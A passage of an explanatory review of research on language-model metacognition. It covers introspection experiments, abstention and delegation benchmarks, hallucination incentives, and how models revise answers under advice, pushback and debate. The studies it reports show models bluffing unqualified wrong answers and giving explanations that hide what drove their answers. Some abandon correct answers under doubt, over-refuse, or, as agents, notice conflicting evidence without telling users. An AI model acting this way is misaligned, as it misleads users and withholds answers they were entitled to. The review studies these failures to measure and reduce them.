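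Another possibility is that as a model gets better at a task, it stops making obvious mistakes, and those that remain may be harder to detect. Cacioli proposed this to explain the inverse link between accuracy and informative confidence, and dropped it when the link proved doubtful, but it could still apply here. Sha and colleagues' tasks also all involved manipulating digits, and assessing a long calculation with one slip in the middle is different from assessing a medical answer that rests on a missing fact.

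### Whether the reports come from inside

A model can give an accurate confidence figure without observing its own internal state. It may have learned from its training text that questions about obscure medieval battles are hard, and lower its figure for that reason, as any outsider could. Language models are also trained on a vast number of people's descriptions of their own thoughts, so they would probably describe an inner life fluently whether or not they could observe anything in themselves. To tell observation from imitation, researchers need cases in which the two would lead to different reports.

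One approach compares the confidence a model expresses with its internal uncertainty instead of with the facts. By this measure, a model that firmly holds a false belief is faithful when it states high confidence. Liu and colleagues report that the numbers and hedges in leading models' answers largely fail to match the models' internal uncertainty, and that specialised prompts did not solve the problem.

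Another test compares how well a model predicts its own behaviour with how well a different model predicts it. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Binder and colleagues (2025) trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations and trained a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately, which suggests that it used information that was not available from its behaviour alone. But Song and colleagues (2025) found no such advantage when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched the probabilities it assigned to the sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. So any access a model has to information about itself in one task may be missing in another.

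In concept-injection experiments, Jack Lindsey (2025) changed a model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text. Certain patterns in these numbers go with particular concepts, such as writing in capital letters. Lindsey added one of these patterns while the model was handling a simple query, then asked whether it noticed anything unusual. In at least some trials, the model described the concept sensibly. For instance, it reported an "overly intense, high-volume concept" when Lindsey added the pattern for capital letters.

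This is better evidence of observation than an ordinary self-description, because nothing in the prompt mentioned capital letters or loudness. But injecting a pattern can make related words more likely, so a model might write about loudness without having detected anything. It therefore matters whether the model reports something unusual only when a pattern is injected. Liu and colleagues conclude that models have some functional awareness of injected concepts, but that this ability is fragile and depends on how developers trained the model after its initial training on text. Success in some trials shows that such reports are possible, but it isn't enough to make any particular report trustworthy.

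Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) adapted neurofeedback, a method from neuroscience, for language models. In a neurofeedback experiment, a person might look at frightening pictures while a computer turns recordings of her brain activity into a fear score, which she tries to lower. For a language model, the researchers choose a direction in its activations, meaning a particular combination of the network's internal numbers, and give the model examples labelled according to that direction. The model then has to report where its own activations lie along the direction, or shift them. They report that models with about 8 billion to 70 billion parameters often did better than chance at such tasks, and could control their activations in some settings. Performance depended on how many examples the model was given, whether the direction had a recognisable meaning, and how much of the variation in the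 activations it accounted for.

If a direction in a model's activations distinguishes cheerful sentences from gloomy ones, the model could learn to give the right labels by reading the sentences, without any access to its activations. Success would be more convincing if the direction matched nothing recognisable in the text. Evidence that a model can control its activations is harder to explain away, because researchers measure the activations directly instead of relying on the model's report. But the model might shift them just by producing cheerful text, much as a person can lower a fear score by thinking about something else.

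Ji-An and colleagues also found that models could report or control only a small part of their activations. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) add a possible reason. Their method, the Jacobian lens, assigns each word or word fragment in a model's vocabulary a direction that shows how disposed the model is to say it. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the work as evidence for a small region of limited capacity within the network's main information stream, which acts as a bottleneck. If everything a model can report has to pass through this bottleneck, even an honest self-description would miss much of the model's processing. That would fit the patchy results of the other experiments, but this explanation is inferred from the network's structure and has not yet been demonstrated.

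### Explaining an answer

Users more often ask why a model gave an answer than what its activations are doing, and there is weaker evidence that models observe their own processing when they explain an answer. Chen and colleagues' experiment with planted hints (2025) showed how often a chain of thought leaves out what influenced the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) had found something similar in earlier models. They gave models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the right answer always came first. The models learned to favour the first option, but when asked to explain their answers, they generally cited the content of the question, as van Duijn and colleagues recount.

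Such explanations resemble the ones people give. In experiments by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that demonstrably had not caused them. On this view, much of what people take for introspection is inferring a plausible reason for what they did. If so, a model that does the same is not obviously worse at introspection than a person, and matching human self-report is not enough to show that an explanation is true. But a doctor who wants to know whether an AI system based its diagnosis on the scan or on a note in the file still needs the actual cause.

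Newer models may be better at describing how they make decisions. Cash and Oppenheimer, in work summarised by Liu and colleagues, asked models how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision. GPT-5 could describe its decision process about as well as people can describe theirs, but GPT-4o, released in 2024, did not show this ability. Claims about weights are fairly easy to check in principle. If someone says price matters twice as much to her as location when she chooses a flat, a statistician can estimate from many of her choices whether it does.

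Accuracy of this kind could still come from inference. Most people who choose flats care about price, so a model that has learned this from its training text might correctly describe the weights it gives to price and other factors by describing what people typically care about. Binder and colleagues' comparison would help test this. If a second model that had seen GPT-5's choices could state the weights equally well, GPT-5's own account would not be evidence that it has special access to them. The account would still be useful to the person reading it, for whom accuracy matters more than whether it came from introspection.

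Researchers can also study a model's confidence without relying on self-reports. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* describes tests modelled on research with animals, which cannot tell an experimenter how sure they are. The tests examine whether a model uses knowledge of its internal states when choosing what to do. Leading models released since early 2024 show increasingly strong evidence that they can assess their own confidence and act on it.

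## Declining or handing over a question

A confidence estimate matters only if someone acts on it. Like a person, a language model that reaches the limits of its knowledge can admit it, qualify its answer, or pass the question to someone better placed to answer. Abstention means declining to answer because the answer is unknown or the question has none. Delegation means handing the question to another person or system.

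A model can err by answering a question it should have declined or handed over, for example by inventing a court case or a drug dose. It can also err by declining or handing over a question it would have answered correctly, which researchers call over-refusal. A test made up only of unanswerable questions cannot detect over-refusal, because a program that always printed "I don't know" would get a perfect score.

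### Questions a model should not be able to answer

Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, wrote 3,000 questions that a model should mostly be unable to answer. The set is called EHQ-3000, after the Epistemic Honesty Quotient that it measures, and has 750 questions of each of four kinds:

- invented entities, such as people, organisations and scientific concepts that do not exist;
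- events that happened after the model's training data ends;
- obscure truths, which are real facts that few texts mention;
- missing text, where the question is about a short document and the researchers have blacked out the answer.

A rule-based program sorts each response into one of four types: an abstention, a hedged answer, an unqualified right answer or an unqualified wrong one. Three scores follow from this:

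restraint = (abstentions + hedged answers) / all responses

avoiding falsehood = 1 − (unqualified wrong answers / all responses)

calibration = 1 − expected calibration error, over unqualified answers only

Suppose a model abstains on 50 of 100 questions, hedges on 10, and answers the other 40 without hedging, getting 10 right and 30 wrong. Its restraint is 0.60 and its score for avoiding falsehood is 0.70. If its calibration is 0.60, its overall score is 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.45 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.645. The researchers gave avoiding falsehood the most weight because they judged that an unhedged falsehood does the most harm. Restraint and avoiding falsehood differ only by the share of right answers given without hedging, which is small in this test, so the two scores measure almost the same thing.

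In August 2026 Şenol and colleagues ran the test on 14 models, with web search and extended reasoning switched off. Overall scores ranged from 0.31 to 0.81, and the four Claude models took the top four places. Half of the 14 are shown here:

| Model | Restraint | Avoiding falsehood | Calibration | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
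| DeepSeek V4 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

GPT-5.4-mini gave unqualified answers to 72% of the questions, and only about 12% of those answers were right. Yet its calibration was the second best of the 14 models. Its expected calibration error of 0.37 means that its average confidence was at most 0.37 above its accuracy, so it must have been below 50%. Instead of declining or adding a qualification, the model gave flat answers and then, when asked, rated them on average as more likely wrong than right.

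High restraint could mean that a model recognises what it doesn't know, or only that it refuses easily. Şenol and colleagues checked this for the missing-text questions by restoring the blacked-out answer and asking again. Models held back in 96.6% of cases when the answer was missing and answered correctly in 99.2% of cases when it was there, which is good evidence that they were responding to the missing text. The other three kinds of question have no such control, such as a matching set about real but little-known institutes, so some of the Claude models' restraint there may be over-refusal. Nearly a quarter of all responses to the obscure questions were unqualified and right, so a model that declined every obscure question would have withheld good answers.

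Models that handled one kind of boundary well also did not always handle another well. Those that did well on invented entities tended to do well on recent events and obscure truths (correlations of 0.82 to 0.95), but scores on missing text were almost unrelated to the rest. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on invented entities and first on missing text, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on invented entities and eleventh on missing text. With only 14 models, a moderate link could have gone undetected. Still, a hospital that wants a model to summarise patient files should test it on files with gaps, not on made-up diseases.

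The exact scores are less reliable than the ranking. Two people who labelled a sample of 560 responses agreed closely with each other but much less with the program, which had understated restraint by about 0.14. It understated restraint less for the Claude models, making them look more restrained relative to the others than they were. Even so, the same four models came top with the human labels.

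An earlier and broader test, *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), combined 20 datasets, including questions that have false premises, give too little information or cannot be answered by anyone. Across 20 models, size made little difference to abstention. Training for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where reasoning models are strongest. Şenol and colleagues excluded any response that used extended reasoning, so their results cannot show whether this has changed. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* claims that GPT-5, released in August 2025, makes up far fewer falsehoods than its predecessors, especially when reasoning. Both findings could be true, because reasoning may help a model work out answers it would otherwise have got wrong and also make it less likely to abstain when there is no answer.

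Newer models do not always abstain more often. Şenol and colleagues compared four pairs of older and newer models from the same families. The newer one scored higher each time, by 0.05 on average, but four pairs are too few to establish a trend. Live in the Future, a little-known website, reports a less encouraging result for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. On AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, the model got 57% of the questions right, a record at the time. But when it did not know the answer, it gave a wrong one almost nine times out of ten instead of abstaining.

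### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for this guessing. A hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model states as fact. For example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The explanation has two parts, one for each stage of training. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a vast body of text. Producing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one, and Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound:

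rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of errors in judging whether a statement is valid

Many facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern and can't be worked out from other facts, so a model can't judge claims about them if they rarely appear in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the bound implies that a model trained only on that text will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

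Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it mostly doesn't, because of how the field grades models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention, and a model that guesses will rank above one that knows the same facts but admits its gaps. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists well-known benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and SWE-bench (programming tasks).

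Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the scoring of the main benchmarks, because they doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would outweigh the rest. In a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, one of them proposes giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for a wrong answer. The size of the penalty sets how sure a model should be before it answers. For a threshold t, the penalty is t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

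p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should abstain. Under the usual grading, the same guess has an expected score of 0.6 points and abstaining scores 0.

The arithmetic is sound, but there are two reasons to doubt that grading explains most of the problem. Developers all face the same public benchmarks, yet restraint in Şenol and colleagues' test ranged from 0.28 to 0.86, so some developers have evidently trained models to hold back despite the incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also blames training on human feedback, which would still favour confident answers if the leaderboards changed.

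The remedy also relies on good monitoring. Suppose that a model is 90% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. If its confidence were accurate, it would gain an average of 0.6 points per answer, so it answers, but it actually loses an average of 0.6. A developer who trained the model under this scoring would see the losses and have a reason to correct the overconfidence, which the usual grading does not provide. The proposal can therefore encourage better monitoring, but it still depends on it.

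Heavy penalties can also favour over-refusal. With t = 0.75, GPT-5.5's reported results on AA-Omniscience would score below −50 points per 100 questions, while a program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0. The comparison is slightly unfair because GPT-5.5 was not answering under that rule, but it shows why a penalised score needs to appear next to plain accuracy. The right threshold also depends on the use, since guesses are welcome when someone is brainstorming titles for a novel but not when someone is asking about heart medicine. The talk therefore lets the threshold vary with the context, so a test has to give the model the threshold.

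According to the talk, training after the first stage could in principle reduce errors to zero, because a model can always abstain. The theory therefore does not support the conclusion Live in the Future draws from it, that bluffing was "structurally inevitable". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the argument in *Nature*, likewise describes the reward for unwarranted guessing as inadvertent.

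### Playing with a teammate

Like stated confidence, abstention can reflect either a model's own uncertainty or how hard a question looks. Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* uses two games, modelled on research with animals, to try to separate these possibilities without asking a model how confident it is.

In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or hands it to a teammate, and tries to get as many right answers for the team as possible. It first sees a record of earlier questions that shows how often the teammate was right. Suppose the model and the teammate would each get half of the questions right. The team can then do better than half only if the model can tell which questions to keep. If it delegates at random, the team gets 50%. If it keeps exactly the questions it knows and the teammate gets half of the others, the team gets 75%.

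Ackerman had already tested each model on the same questions, so he could check whether it kept the ones it had got right. He then removed the effect of visible signs of difficulty, such as the question's topic and length. The remaining correlation between keeping a question and having got it right never exceeded 0.3 in any model on any of four question sets (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). When he compared the models' decisions with the spread of their token probabilities instead, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Many models therefore used some information about themselves, but only weakly.

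Ackerman asked models to estimate how many college-educated people would know the answer to each question. Combined with other visible signs of difficulty in the question, these estimates often predicted delegation at least as well as the model's own earlier performance did. Some of these signs misled the models. For instance, several models handed over more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. They seem to have been relying on a general idea of what is hard that did not fit their own abilities.

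Nearly all of OpenAI's models instead answered too many questions themselves, GPT-5 most of all. Some models rarely delegated even when the record showed that their teammate was always right. Ackerman suspects that this reluctance comes from the personality developers give a model in training. It can hide a model's ability to tell which questions it is likely to get wrong, because a model that answers almost everything itself reveals little about that ability through its choices.

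Only one of the models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, ever led its team to a higher score than either member would have achieved alone. The gains were 5.4 percentage points on one set of questions and 8.6 on another. In most cases the team did clearly worse than its better member would have alone, so a fixed rule of always answering or always delegating would have worked better.

The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman showed the model a question from the earlier test, told it that its previous answer was wrong without showing it that answer, and asked for a different one. The model therefore had to work out what it would have said and avoid it. In comparison trials, he told the model that its response had been lost and asked it to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best changed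 only about half as often as they should have. Ackerman could rule out other explanations, such as models adding randomness to their choices, on both sets of questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. These three came from the same company whose models delegated too little, so anticipating an answer and knowing when to delegate a question seem to be separate skills.

Ackerman's newest models date from August 2025, and he found improvement over time, so the weak effects may no longer hold for current ones.

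### Telling a model about its weaknesses

If poor monitoring were the only obstacle, giving a model accurate information about itself should help. *MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested this on 16 models from eight developers. Wang, an independent researcher, first measured each model's accuracy in eight subjects and counted a subject as weak if the model scored below its own median. The models then worked on 597 tasks, each with two parts that needed different skills. For each part, a model could answer on its own, use a tool or hand the part over. The main measure was the share of parts in weak subjects that a model answered on its own and got wrong.

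| Condition | Went ahead and failed in weak subjects |
|---|---|
| No information about itself | 60.0% |
| Shown its own scores | 60.5% |
| Shown its scores and told how to act on them | 51.4% |
| A separate program decides, using the scores | 14.3% |

Showing models their scores made no measurable difference. Adding an instruction helped somewhat, but the models still attempted and failed about half of the parts. Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control rather than monitoring, and *Agentic Cognitive Depth* bases a similar view of agents on these results.

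The models in the second row may have acted reasonably, however. Learning that it is right 40% of the time in a subject does not teach a model that failing is worse than handing over. If the two seem equally bad, going ahead makes sense, just as guessing does under the usual grading. The models' behavior in the third row is harder to excuse, because there they also had an instruction. But a model cannot tell from its score for a whole subject which questions it will get wrong, so even a model with good control would have had to act on crude information.

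The large drop in the last row is weak evidence about the models, because the program made the decision for them. It is also weaker evidence about the program than it seems. The models would have failed on 61.3% of the parts that the program handed over and managed the rest by themselves. Handing over everything in a weak subject would give roughly the same figure, since the models failed about 60% of the time there. Wang reports that choosing individual questions by the model's confidence worked much less well for the same number of hand-overs. But the measure counts only failures in weak subjects, which are the subjects the program hands over, so it was bound to favour the program.

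A fairer measure is how often the whole system gets the right answer, which depends on the helper who takes over the question. In Wang's data, the helper was right about half the time, and the program raised overall success from 37.3% to 47.5%. With a helper who was right 80% of the time, the estimated gain would be 25 points. Even crude delegation can therefore be worthwhile, as long as the helper is better than the model at the questions handed over.

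The study is a single-author preprint, and most of the models it tested are older open ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the only leading proprietary model. Some of the figures are inconsistent. For instance, the text gives 93.7% as the highest failure rate without help, but the results table lists DeepSeek-V3 at 100%. Twenty people who took the same tests had a failure rate of zero, but they had also scored near the maximum on the original questions, so they had few weaknesses to manage.

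### Professed humility

A model can also be humble in what it says about itself. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) gave a questionnaire on intellectual humility to seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and to 35 physicians and psychologists. Its nine items, each scored from 1 to 5, cover, for instance, how willing someone is to reconsider a belief given new evidence. The models averaged 41.4 out of 45 and the experts 29.0.

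Both groups also judged fictional cases of people with autism, ADHD or dyslexia, the way disability boards in Poland do. They rated how well each person functioned and decided whether that person needed constant or long-term care. Wodziński and colleagues found no significant relationship between ratings and decisions in either group, though one would expect the people with the lowest ratings to receive support most often. Higher humility scores were not associated with more consistent judgments.

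This is weaker evidence against the models than it may seem. The samples were small, and the models' scores clustered near the top of the scale, which left little variation to predict anything with. A rating and a decision can also differ for good reasons. For example, a boy with severe dyslexia may function badly at school and still be able to live independently.

We can still learn something about the questionnaire from the gap between 41 and 29. When a person agrees that she might be wrong, it can be a real concession, but a developer can train a model to agree with such statements without changing how it handles any case. Wodziński and colleagues themselves suspect that the scale mostly measures sycophancy and training in modesty. They also asked what "basic life needs" means in the law. Most models, like most physicians, defined it as physical survival and self-care, while most psychologists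 included emotional and social needs. The models granted support about as often as the physicians did, and less often than the psychologists.

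## Responding to contrary evidence and to pushback

When someone disagrees with a language model, it can wrongly keep its answer despite good evidence or abandon it because of bad evidence. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025) cites a 2023 study in which models abandoned correct beliefs during persuasive conversations, and a 2024 study in which most models failed to revise their conclusions when given contradictory information. To judge a particular case, we need to know how much the model's confidence should have changed.

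### How far confidence should move

Suppose that a model is 70% sure that B is the right answer to a question with two options, and an independent adviser picks A. If the adviser is right a share r of the time, Bayes' rule gives the model's new confidence:

new confidence in B = 0.7 × (1 − r) / [0.7 × (1 − r) + 0.3 × r]

The model and the adviser can disagree in only two ways. Either B is right and the adviser is wrong, which has a probability of 0.7 × (1 − r), or A is right and so is the adviser, which has a probability of 0.3 × r. The formula is the first probability divided by the sum of the two.

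If the adviser is right 60% of the time, the model's confidence in its answer should fall to 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.18), or about 61%, and it should keep that answer. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, its confidence should fall to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 37%, and it should switch to A. The two answers are equally likely when the adviser is right 70% of the time, which matches the model's initial confidence. An adviser who is right half the time is no better than a coin toss and should not change the model's confidence.

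A fair test has to vary how reliable the adviser is, because a model that never changed its mind would pass a test that used only the 60% adviser, and a model that always gave way would pass one that used only the 80% adviser.

### Advice from another model

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, mostly on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. They asked it to choose between two options for a city's latitude and recorded its token confidence, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then showed it advice from an invented language model with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100%. The advice matched Gemma's answer, contradicted it, or was blanked out. Inventing the adviser let the researchers combine any advice with any stated accuracy.

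They also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer. In half the conditions the answer stayed in the conversation, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". Nobody could do this with human participants, who would remember their answer.

When its first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time. For the less accurate advisers, the researchers worked out how sure Gemma had to be before it kept its answer at least half the time:

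| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which it should keep its answer | Confidence at which it usually did |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | above 50% | above 77% |
| 60% | above 60% | above 92% |
| 70% | above 70% | above 96% |

Gemma usually abandoned an answer it was 75% sure of when an adviser that was right only half the time disagreed. On average, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far, which is nearly correct. When Gemma got no advice and could not see its first answer, its confidence was almost exactly right, so asking the question twice did not cause the overreaction.

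The figure of 2.58 depends on the adviser's mistakes being independent of Gemma's. The prompt described the adviser as trained on exactly the same data, and models with the same training may well make the same mistakes. This would change how far confidence should move but not the middle column of the table, since a model should never switch to the answer of an adviser who is less likely to be right than it is.

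When Gemma could see its first answer, it gave way to opposing advice only 39% of the time. When it could see that answer but received no advice, its confidence still ended up 21 percentage points too high, although it had learned nothing new. The two errors partly cancelled out, so with its answer in view and an adviser against it, Gemma's final confidence was on average only about 9 points above the ideal. This is the normal situation in a chat, so a tester who looked only at average confidence could easily miss both errors.

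Gemma seems to have stuck with its answer because the answer was its own. When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, Gemma changed it 33% of the time, about as often as when no answer was visible. To check whether Gemma was just copying the visible answer, they asked it which of two numbers was even and replaced its right answer with a wrong one. Gemma corrected the answer in about three quarters of cases, so its response evidently still depended on the question.

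Newer work supports this part of the result. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six recent open models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. The size of the effect is less certain, because Zhuang et al. (2025), in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, found that it varied greatly with the wording of the prompt, grew when agents believed they were in control, and might be weaker in larger models. The evidence that models give criticism too much weight is older. Kumaran and colleagues found this tendency in Gemma and in GPT-4o, a 2024 model, but could not check o1-preview because they had no access to its token probabilities.

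One possible cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user against the evidence or the interests of others. Training on human feedback can encourage it. But Kumaran and colleagues note that a merely sycophantic model should also give too much weight to advice that agrees with it, and Gemma hardly did. Sycophancy also does not explain why Gemma was more likely to keep its answer when shown that answer. Kumaran and colleagues suggest testing models trained without human feedback to show whether that training is the cause.

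### Pushback without evidence

Unlike the adviser in this experiment, users have no stated accuracy, and they often just ask whether the model is sure, without offering evidence. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that when researchers asked models to rethink their answers, the models often changed them. The second answers were often less accurate than the first, and sometimes less accurate than random guessing. How often the models changed their answers depended on how the researchers phrased the request.

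Accuracy below chance is hard to explain as careless rechecking. A model that guessed again at random would score near chance. To do worse, it has to abandon right answers systematically. For example, a model that is right on 80% of two-option questions and switches every time will score only 20%. These models may have treated the request to rethink as a hint that they were wrong.

"Are you sure?" is weak evidence of a mistake, because people probably question wrong answers more often than right ones. A model that is 95% sure should still keep its answer, while one that is 55% sure has good reason to check again. The model has to estimate for itself how much weight the doubt deserves. The study is from 2024, so it is limited evidence of how current models respond to doubt expressed without a reason. Giving way is easier to detect on factual questions than when a user wants support in a personal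 quarrel, because a factual question has an answer to check against.

### Debates in which both sides grow surer

In Prasad and Nguyen's experiment, models faced actual counter-arguments. Ten models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, held 60 three-round debates on six policy motions. After each of its speeches, a model privately gave its chance of winning as a "bet" from 0 to 100. It made its first bet before seeing any of its opponent's case.

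Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. The average bet should therefore be 50%, even if one debater is much better than the other. Models also debated copies of themselves, in some cases after being told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%.

| Debate | Average bet after first speech | Average bet after last speech |
|---|---|---|
| Between different models | 72.9% | 83.3% |
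| Between copies of one model | 64.1% | 75.2% |
| Between copies told that their chance was 50% | 50.0% | 57.1% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides finished more than 75% sure of winning. People also start debates overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study in which American college debaters put their chance of winning at 65% on average, though their estimates varied much more than the models' did. The rise in the models' confidence during the debate is more worrying, because by then each model had read arguments against its position.

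Part of the rise may come from the design. At each bet, a model could see its own latest speech but not its opponent's speech from the same round, so it always had one more speech for its own side than against it. A well-calibrated model would allow for the missing reply. The researchers also told the models to think of the bets as dollar amounts, and the best amount to bet doesn't always match the chance of winning. But models that were told their chance was 50% opened with an average bet of exactly 50, so they seem to have treated the bets as probabilities.

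The experiment cannot show which debaters were overconfident, because the AI judges disagreed with one another and some individual judges gave different verdicts on the same debate. Not every model started out overconfident. Gemini 2.0 Flash's opening bets averaged 43% when it debated copies of itself.

Opposition raised confidence in these debates, whereas in the advice experiment it lowered confidence too far. One difference is that the debaters had each written several speeches for their own side, and models tend to trust what they have written. Kumaran and colleagues also measured confidence by token probabilities, while the bets were stated confidence. A follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), reports that token probabilities follow the evidence for an answer and whether it is right, while stated confidence is closer to a sign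 of how ready the model is to commit itself. If this is true of debates too, the rising bets may partly show that the models were becoming more committed to their own side.

The bets still matter in practice because users normally see a model's stated confidence. They were also fairly easy to influence. Telling models to consider how their opponent could win reduced the average rise to about 3 points.

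### Agents that find conflicting evidence

An agent usually finds contrary evidence in its own search results, and its user may read only the final answer. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, tested how agents handle such evidence. In some tasks, they compared an agent given a factual question and two contradictory passages with one given the same question and two passages that agreed.

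The other tasks were long research problems from three existing benchmarks, GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp. For each model, the researchers picked problems where it had answered wrongly without tools and kept the same answer when asked again. An agent that then searched well would find evidence against a firmly held answer.

They scored humility separately from accuracy, using three measures:

- Identify is how well the agent noticed specific conflicts or missing facts before its final answer.
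- Solve is the share of cases with a noticed problem in which the agent then made a new tool call and finished properly, without repeating an earlier call or running out of steps.
- Escalate is the share of wrong final answers in which the agent told the user about a specific conflict or a rival answer.

Identify is an F1 score:

F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

P is the share of flagged tasks that were conflict tasks, and R is the share of conflict tasks that the agent flagged. An agent that flagged every task would have a perfect R but a poor P, so it would not score well.

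Sun and colleagues tested five systems, each a model combined with a harness. They were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenHands with GPT-5 (listed in one place as GPT-5.2), Qwen-Agent with two sizes of Qwen3.5, and Nemotron-ToolOrchestra with a model of 8 billion parameters. The results for two of them on the conflict tasks show how far accuracy and humility can come apart:

| System and benchmark | Accuracy | Identify | Solve | Escalate |
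|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, BrowseComp | 55.2% | 90.0% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron, BrowseComp | 8.3% | 32.2% | 59.3% | 41.0% |
| Claude Code, MoNaCo | 8.3% | 33.7% | 37.8% | 13.9% |
| Nemotron, MoNaCo | 30.2% | 37.8% | 8.0% | 38.8% |

On BrowseComp, Claude Code was much better than Nemotron at finding answers and noticing conflicts, but it never told the user about a conflict when its answer was wrong. Its F1 of 90% means it must have noticed a conflict in at least 82% of the conflict tasks, or 95 of 116. It got 52 of the 116 wrong, so it must have noticed a conflict in at least 31 of those without telling the user. In some of them, it may have wrongly thought it had resolved the conflict.

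Sun and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy tends to go with less humility. Across all their combinations of system and benchmark, the fitted Escalate rate falls from about 38% where accuracy is lowest to under 10% where it is highest. This trend rests on fewer than 20 combinations, and the MoNaCo rows in the table go against it, since Nemotron was more accurate there and also disclosed conflicts more often. The Escalate rate is also measured only on wrong answers, and a better agent's remaining mistakes may be harder for it to spot.

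The measure also gives no credit for a general warning such as "please verify this" or for a plain "I don't know", so an agent that abstained could score zero. A bare answer with no explanation fails automatically. GPT-5 was the judge, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 72% of a sample of final answers. Some of the percentages are based on very few cases. Claude Code got only two of the 11 GAIA conflict tasks wrong, so its 50% Escalate rate there reflects one answer.

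Accuracy dropped most on the questions with two passages. Four of the systems got between 39% and 65% right when the passages agreed and between 3% and 7% when they conflicted. An agent that picked a passage at random should do better than this if either passage's answer could count as right, so the marking may be part of the reason. The judge's instructions accept an answer only if it covers every reference answer, and under a similar rule an agent would have to report both versions to be marked right.

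The agents seem able to express doubt when told to. When the researchers added a short instruction to acknowledge conflicts and remaining uncertainty, GPT-5's Escalate rate on MoNaCo rose from 1.6% to 60.7%, though its accuracy fell from 30.1% to 23.2%. The researchers suspect that benchmark grading encourages agents to stay silent about their doubts, just as it encourages guessing.

### Weighing the source of a claim

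Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, offer a broader theory of why models misjudge evidence. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler used the term "metacognitive myopia" to describe how people can be very good at using the information in front of them yet mostly overlook where it came from and whether it is valid. Scholten and colleagues argue that language models have the same fault. On their account, a model learns the patterns in its training text very accurately but cannot notice that the text is a skewed sample of the world, or correct for it.

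Researchers have described five ways a model can mishandle information. It fails to discount unreliable sources, and it gives extra weight to repeated claims. It neglects base rates, for instance when a question's wording restricts which information it draws on. It prefers options that people have written more about, and it draws conclusions about individuals from patterns that hold only for groups. The researchers regard the first three as fairly well established and the last two as predictions that still need testing.

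A model should not count a copied objection as new evidence. If three independent advisers, each right 60% of the time, all disagree with a model that is 70% sure of its answer, its confidence should fall to 61%, then 51%, then 41%, and it should change its answer. If the second and third advisers copied the first, its confidence should stop at 61%. A model that cannot tell copies from independent reports will change its answer when it should not.

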